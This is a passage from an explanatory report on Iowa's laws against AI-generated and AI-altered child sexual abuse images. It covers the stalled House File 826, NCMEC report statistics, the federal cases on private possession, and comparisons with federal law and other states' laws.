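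Fremont County announced arrests two weeks after the first report. Deputies found the pictures on students' phones, which may be enough for a possession charge. An app maker's records matter more when police need to prove who created an image, or when the files are gone. The heavier charges in Cascade depended on who made the images, so prosecutors there probably needed more evidence.

AI also complicates investigations into real abuse. Ritland, the Mahaska County attorney, has said prosecutors increasingly find AI images mixed with traditional CSAM and have effectively no way to tell them apart. SF 2243 does not help if prosecutors cannot show that a real child appears in a picture, which is why Ritland supports HF 826.

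### What the report and conviction counts measure

NCMEC says its CyberTipline received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. These are reports with any "nexus" to generative AI, which NCMEC says includes chats and other activity as well as images that its staff judged to be AI-generated.

Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 2025 reports. They came from scans of AI training data, not from users making images, and contained nothing that police could act on. Stanford CIS, an internet law center at Stanford University, noted that Amazon had submitted about 380,000 reports in the first half of the year and said none involved AI-generated material. After human review, Amazon found that 99.6% of its training-data reports for the year were false positives and withdrew 1,093,671 of them.

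The most relevant category, users who generated or possessed AI-made CSAM, accounted for a little over 7,000 reports in 2025, less than half a percent of the headline total. More than 30,000 other reports concerned attempts to generate it. These figures are not specific to Iowa, and they are a poor measure of how many images exist, because one report can cover many files and images made unnoticed on a private computer go unreported.

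In fiscal year 2025, the first full year of the 2024 laws, Iowa state courts recorded 228 convictions of 96 people under section 728.12, according to the fiscal note on HF 2515. The analysts did not count convictions involving altered images separately. A separate count would still have missed nearly every case described above, because juvenile adjudications are not convictions and federal convictions fall under different statutes.

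### Warnings to students and parents

On August 19, 2025, about a month before the Cascade charges, Attorney General Brenna Bird publicly warned that deepfakes used for bullying are "not a harmless prank" but a crime, and told families to report them to local police. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Warns of Deepfake Dangers* (2025) also refers to Take It Down and to StopNCII, a similar removal service for adults. It mentions the new federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which criminalizes publishing such images and, from May 2026, requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

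Bird's warning describes "creating and sharing" a sexual deepfake as a crime in Iowa. It does not mention that just keeping one of a classmate can be a felony, which is probably the point teenagers are least likely to know.

After the Cascade investigation, the Dubuque County sheriff's office, the Dubuque police and the county attorney's office developed a school presentation called "Think Before You Share!" It warns students that receiving, keeping or forwarding a sexual image of a minor can have serious legal consequences, even for someone who did not make it. It advises students who receive one to tell police, school officials or a trusted parent immediately, and not to forward it. Once police know about the image, it says students should follow the investigators' instructions and not keep a copy. It also explains that platforms often preserve data that users think they have deleted, and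 that police can obtain it with a subpoena or a warrant.

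## Fully generated images and how Iowa compares with other states

Ritland, the Mahaska County attorney, says Iowa law generally does not prohibit fully generated images unless someone distributes them to a minor. That is nearly right, but one other offense in chapter 728 of the Iowa Code can apply.

### What Iowa can already prosecute

SF 2243 requires a real child, but the obscenity offenses in chapter 728 depend only on what a picture shows.

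Section 728.2, the offense Ritland has in mind, forbids adults other than a parent or guardian from giving or showing obscene material to a minor. The chapter defines obscene material by what is suitable for minors, so a sexually explicit image will usually qualify. A second offense carries at least a year of confinement, and a third is a class D felony with at least three years.

The additional offense is section 728.4, on hard-core pornography. It applies to anyone who knowingly rents, sells or offers "patently offensive representations" of certain sex acts, actual or simulated, or of lewd exhibition of the genitals. The material must also appeal to prurient interest and lack serious value. A first offense is an aggravated misdemeanor, and later ones are class D felonies. The section doesn't require the material to depict a real person, so a county attorney could probably charge someone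 today for selling fully generated images.

An adult who makes such images, keeps them or gives them to other adults for free still commits no clear offense under chapter 728. Cities and counties cannot fill this gap, because section 728.11 bars them from regulating the availability of obscene material.

SF 2243 also leaves out most images in which software makes real adults look like children. In one such case, a federal jury in Missouri in June 2026 convicted a man who, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026), had used an AI website to depict female celebrities as minors suffering sexual abuse.

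### What House File 826 would do

Hayes introduced a bill to close these gaps, HF 81, in January 2025, and the House Judiciary Committee reissued it that March as *House File 826*. The bill would create a new section 728.13 on "obscene material involving a minor". A picture would have to show, or appear to show, a minor engaging in a prohibited sexual act and be obscene under the Supreme Court's test, judged by adult community standards. The bill expressly does not require that the minor exist.

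It would be a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or receive such material, to possess it with intent to distribute it, or to attempt any of these. The offense would not cover simple possession. A first offense would be an aggravated misdemeanor, the same grade as harassment under HF 2240. A later offense would be a class D felony, and earlier convictions for several other sex offenses against minors would count as prior offenses. Offenders would have to register as tier I sex offenders for ten years.

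These penalties are lighter than those for altered images. Someone who generated and distributed hundreds of images of invented children would face a misdemeanor on a first count, while someone who privately kept one fake nude of a classmate would face a felony. The difference makes sense if the felony is meant to protect the child in the picture.

The bill exempts bona fide law enforcement and judicial activity, as well as educational uses in accredited schools, public libraries and educational programs. It also shields internet service providers. The Iowa Cable and Telecommunications Association had objected at the January hearing that HF 81 would make its members liable for images they merely carried (Marchel Hoff, 2025, *Iowa bill would criminalize AI-generated child sex abuse materials*).

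### How the bill stalled

The House passed HF 826 by 96-0 on March 26, 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *HF 826*. The Senate assigned it to a subcommittee five days later but took no further action for almost 11 months. In February 2026 the Senate named a new subcommittee, which recommended the bill on March 4. The Senate Judiciary Committee backed it two weeks later with an amendment.

That amendment, the Iowa Legislature's *House File 826 S-5106*, would have protected people who make a good-faith effort to prevent, detect or report such material, provided they worked with the police, a court or a recognized reporting system, or referred the material to one of them. The exemption could have helped a school official who receives an image while looking into a complaint. SF 2243 has no equivalent exemption.

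On March 26, 2026, HF 826 went onto the Senate's "unfinished business" calendar. Bleeding Heartland's *Where bills on property tax, pipelines and more stand after second funnel* explains that legislative leaders use that label to save bills from a procedural deadline. The Senate could therefore have voted on the bill at any time until the session ended on May 3, but it never did.

There appears to be no public explanation. Opposition in committee is unlikely to be the cause, since both the subcommittee and the full committee recommended passage. Time may have been short. Iowa Public Radio's *Iowa Legislature ends 2026 session with a last-minute deal on property taxes* (2026) describes a final weekend taken up by property taxes and budget bills, and the Senate's amendment would have required another House vote. But the legislature unanimously passed a bill on chatbots that year, so HF 826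 was probably also a low priority for Senate leaders.

The 2026 session was the second half of the 91st General Assembly (Bleeding Heartland, *What passed, what failed, what's already law from the legislature's 2025 session*, 2025), so supporters need a new bill in 2027 and must start again in the House. Ritland has said he will try to get the proposal reintroduced, and Dubuque County Sheriff Joe Kennedy also wants legislators to take it up again. No one appears to have filed a new bill by early December 2026.

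### Ritland's case for the bill

Ritland's most practical argument is about who can prosecute. Federal law already covers obscene images of invented children, but he says federal authorities typically focus on larger investigations that cross state lines. A county attorney who finds fully generated images on a local man's computer has no state charge to bring if the man neither sold them nor showed them to a minor.

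The bill would also let prosecutors charge a defendant with receiving obscene material instead of possessing CSAM when they cannot prove that a child is real. This would be only a partial solution, because the maximum sentence for a first offense would be two years instead of five, and prosecutors would have to prove that the picture is obscene and that the defendant received it.

Ritland also argues that the images cause harm even though they show no real child. In a handout for legislators, he wrote that the images inspire people to abuse children, help offenders groom children online, support the market for traditional CSAM and complicate prosecutions. He has also said that offenders use AI images to pose as minors and get real sexual pictures from children.

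The claim that the images inspire abuse is the least certain of these. A federal appeals court reviewed some of the research in 2026 and called the results inconclusive. It cited a 2021 U.S. Sentencing Commission study, which found that 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing CSAM had engaged in aggravating conduct, earlier or at the same time. That figure does not show that the images caused the conduct, and it does not concern AI images. The court also cited an earlier report in which the commission said that most research suggests viewing CSAM does not by itself cause people to commit sex offenses.

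### Private possession and the Constitution

The four arguments in Ritland's handout closely match those the federal government made, unsuccessfully, in *Ashcroft*. HF 826 depends on them less because it requires obscenity, unlike the 1996 law that *Ashcroft* struck down. A state does not ordinarily need to prove that obscene material leads to abuse before banning its distribution.

The main exception is possession at home. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing obscene films in his house. It held that states' broad power to regulate obscenity does not extend to mere possession at home. The Court later held in *Osborne* that this protection does not cover CSAM that shows real children.

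Congress passed the PROTECT Act in 2003 in response to *Ashcroft*. One section of that act, 18 U.S.C. 1466A, was the model for HF 826. Subsection (a) makes it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess with intent to distribute an obscene depiction of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. Subsection (b) makes it a crime simply to possess one. Neither subsection requires the minor to be real. HF 826 follows subsection (a) but leaves out subsection (b), and its penalties are far lower than the federal range of five to 20 years for a first offense.

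An early test of the federal law took place in Iowa, where prosecutors charged a Glenwood man with receiving and possessing Japanese comics that showed the sexual abuse of fictional children. In *United States v. Handley*, federal district judge Gritzner (2008) upheld the clauses of section 1466A that require obscenity. He struck down two alternative clauses that required only that a graphic picture lack serious value, not that it also be patently offensive and appeal to prurient interest. The U.S. Department of Justice (2008) told Congress that it would not appeal. HF 826 avoids the problem because it includes the whole obscenity test.

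Gritzner also rejected the defendant's argument from *Stanley*. He reasoned that the comics had moved in interstate commerce, and that nobody has a right to receive or possess obscene material that has traveled that way. The defendant then pleaded guilty to one count of possession, and the court sentenced him to six months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to *Glenwood, Iowa Man Sentenced to Six Month Imprisonment* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Iowa, 2010). Because of the plea, no appeals court reviewed Gritzner's reasoning.

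On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reached a different conclusion in *United States v. Anderegg*. Prosecutors allege that a Wisconsin man used AI to generate hundreds of images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with production, distribution, transfer to a minor and possession, and conceded that the images could not be linked to any real child. The district court dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

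The opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), upholds the dismissal. The government had relied on interstate commerce, as Gritzner did. The judges answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and that the commerce requirement exists mainly to give Congress authority to legislate. Their view is stronger because nearly every computer has crossed a state line, and Gritzner's reading would therefore leave very little of the right that *Stanley* recognized.

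The government also cited much the same harms as Ritland's handout. The court found that *Ashcroft* had already rejected each of these arguments and that the government had offered no stronger evidence this time. It expressed misgivings about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, but held that only the Supreme Court could change the rule.

Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance. They raised an argument the government had not made, based on research that found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset for training image generators. If demand for AI images increases demand for real CSAM to train on, the market argument becomes much stronger. PACT, a child-protection group, also urges the Court to revisit *Ashcroft* in its response to the ruling, *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026).

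Iowa lies in the Eighth Circuit, where *Anderegg* is not binding and the precedents favor prosecutors. In *United States v. Buie* (2019), the Eighth Circuit rejected a claim that the federal possession clause is invalid in general, known as a facial challenge. *Anderegg* concerned only one defendant's possession at home, so the two decisions do not directly conflict. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit upheld an Arkansas man's conviction for receiving three obscene anime images, reasoning that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images whether the children in them are real or fictional. That opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent.

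HF 826 would therefore probably survive a general challenge, but its four main prohibitions are not equally safe:

- **Distribution** is the safest, because *Stanley* gives nobody a right to sell or share obscene material.
- **Possession with intent to distribute** is nearly as safe, since the crime lies in the plan to share.
- **Receipt** has support from *Seaton* and from older Supreme Court decisions, which hold that the right to keep obscene material at home does not include a right to obtain it from others.
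- **Production** is the most open to challenge when a person generates an image at home and shows it to nobody.

A defendant in the last situation could argue that if he may keep the image, he may also make it. Iowa could answer that *Stanley* protects only possession. The district court in *Anderegg* let the production charge go ahead, but the Seventh Circuit did not consider that charge because only the possession count was on appeal.

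HF 826 omits simple possession, but it would punish both making and receiving such an image, and anyone who has one has usually done one or the other. The omission would therefore protect people mainly when prosecutors cannot prove how or when they made or received it.

### Drawings and fictional characters

The main free-speech objection to HF 826 is that it would cover "any visual depiction", including drawings, and not just realistic AI images. Srinivas, the Democrat who had questioned the 2024 bill, said at the January 2025 hearing that she did not want a 14-year-old to end up on the sex offender registry for "just making a drawing".

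Srinivas's amendment, *House File 826 H-1193*, would have limited the offense to realistic depictions of a person recognizable as a minor. She withdrew it the day after filing and voted for the bill. The obscenity test would protect many drawings, particularly those with serious artistic value, but *Handley* and *Seaton* show that prosecutors use the federal model against cartoons. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court in March to review the *Seaton* conviction, stressing that it rested on a cartoon that depicted no real or real-looking person.

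Her amendment would have weakened the bill only slightly, because Ritland's arguments about proof and about offenders posing as children apply only to pictures that look real, and the bill would still have covered realistic AI images. A new bill in 2027 could include the same limit.

Another objection is that invented characters have no age. The defendant in *Handley* argued that nobody can reliably tell a drawn 16-year-old from a drawn 19-year-old, so the law was too vague. Gritzner answered that close cases do not make a law vague, because the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt addresses them. That requirement protects a defendant at trial but is less help to an artist who wants to know in advance what is legal.

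### The federal act, the chatbot law and other states

By August 2025, 45 states had laws against AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to Enough Abuse, a child-protection group that tracks these laws by state. The count combines altered and fully generated images, so it does not show how many states have closed the gap that remains in Iowa.

| Subject | Iowa | Federal law | Examples from other states |
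|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images of minors | Possession is a felony | Possession, production and distribution are felonies | Two Pennsylvania boys admitted 59 felony counts |
| Fully generated images | A crime to sell them or give them to a minor, if obscene | A crime to make, share or receive them, if obscene | A Louisiana bill on using AI to create CSAM cleared a committee in March 2026 |
| Adult deepfakes | A crime to distribute them with intent to intimidate, annoy or alarm | A crime to publish them if this causes harm or is meant to | At least ten states had restrictions by March 2024 |
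| Platforms and toolmakers | Chatbot operators must protect minors | Platforms must remove images on request | Minnesota's House passed a ban on "nudification" technology |

Colorado's *S.G.H.* ruling, in October 2025, concerned AI-altered images of minors under a statute that the legislature had not yet amended. In Iowa, SF 2243 prevents that dispute for possession after July 1, 2024, but the same kind of dispute can still arise over the two heavier offenses that prosecutors charged in the Cascade case.

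The main difference between the case in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and the one in Cascade is that the Lancaster outcome was public. Two boys there admitted 59 felony counts over AI images. In Cascade, only the families and officials involved know what the judge decided. A public outcome gives other students and parents a clearer warning, but it does not settle the law, because a court can accept an admission without ruling on a disputed reading of the statute.

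The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers some deepfakes of adults that HF 2240 does not. It prohibits publishing a realistic sexual deepfake of an identifiable adult online without consent if the publisher intends to cause harm or the publication causes it, including psychological or reputational harm. Someone who posts a fake to amuse friends may therefore violate federal law even if Iowa prosecutors cannot prove intent to alarm anyone. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three when the victim is a minor. The act also punishes threats to publish, which helps against sextortion.

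HF 2240 is broader than the federal crime in other ways. The federal crime covers only fakes that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real picture, while Iowa's covers fakes of any recognizable person and does not require online sharing.

The federal act's 48-hour removal rule, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, also gives victims a way to have images taken down, a remedy neither 2024 law offers. The rule doesn't reach fully generated images because they show no identifiable person who could request removal.

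Iowa placed its own duties on AI companies in 2026 with SF 2417. Operators of conversational chatbots that interact with minors must disclose that the user is talking to AI, offer parental controls and take steps to prevent sexually explicit interactions. They also need procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, and their chatbots may not pose as licensed mental health professionals. The law requires companies to take preventive steps, whereas the 2024 laws punish individuals after an image exists. It probably wouldn't cover an app that only turns photographs into fake nudes, because it concerns conversations. A broader Iowa proposal, described in BillTrack50's *IA SF2159* (2026), would have set civil penalties for creating or distributing child sexual exploitation material. It went to a committee in January 2026.

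Other states have considered restricting the AI tools themselves. The Minnesota House voted by a wide margin to ban nudification technology (Session Daily, *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*). In Louisiana, a Senate committee approved two bills without objection on March 10, 2026. Louisiana Legislature's *SB42 by Edmonds* (2026) would prohibit using AI to create CSAM, and *SB110 by Cloud* (2026) would prohibit using a child's image to train AI to produce it. SB110 would apply before anyone had generated an image. Iowa's possession offense applies only once an image exists, and a company does not commit it merely because a customer uses its software to make one.
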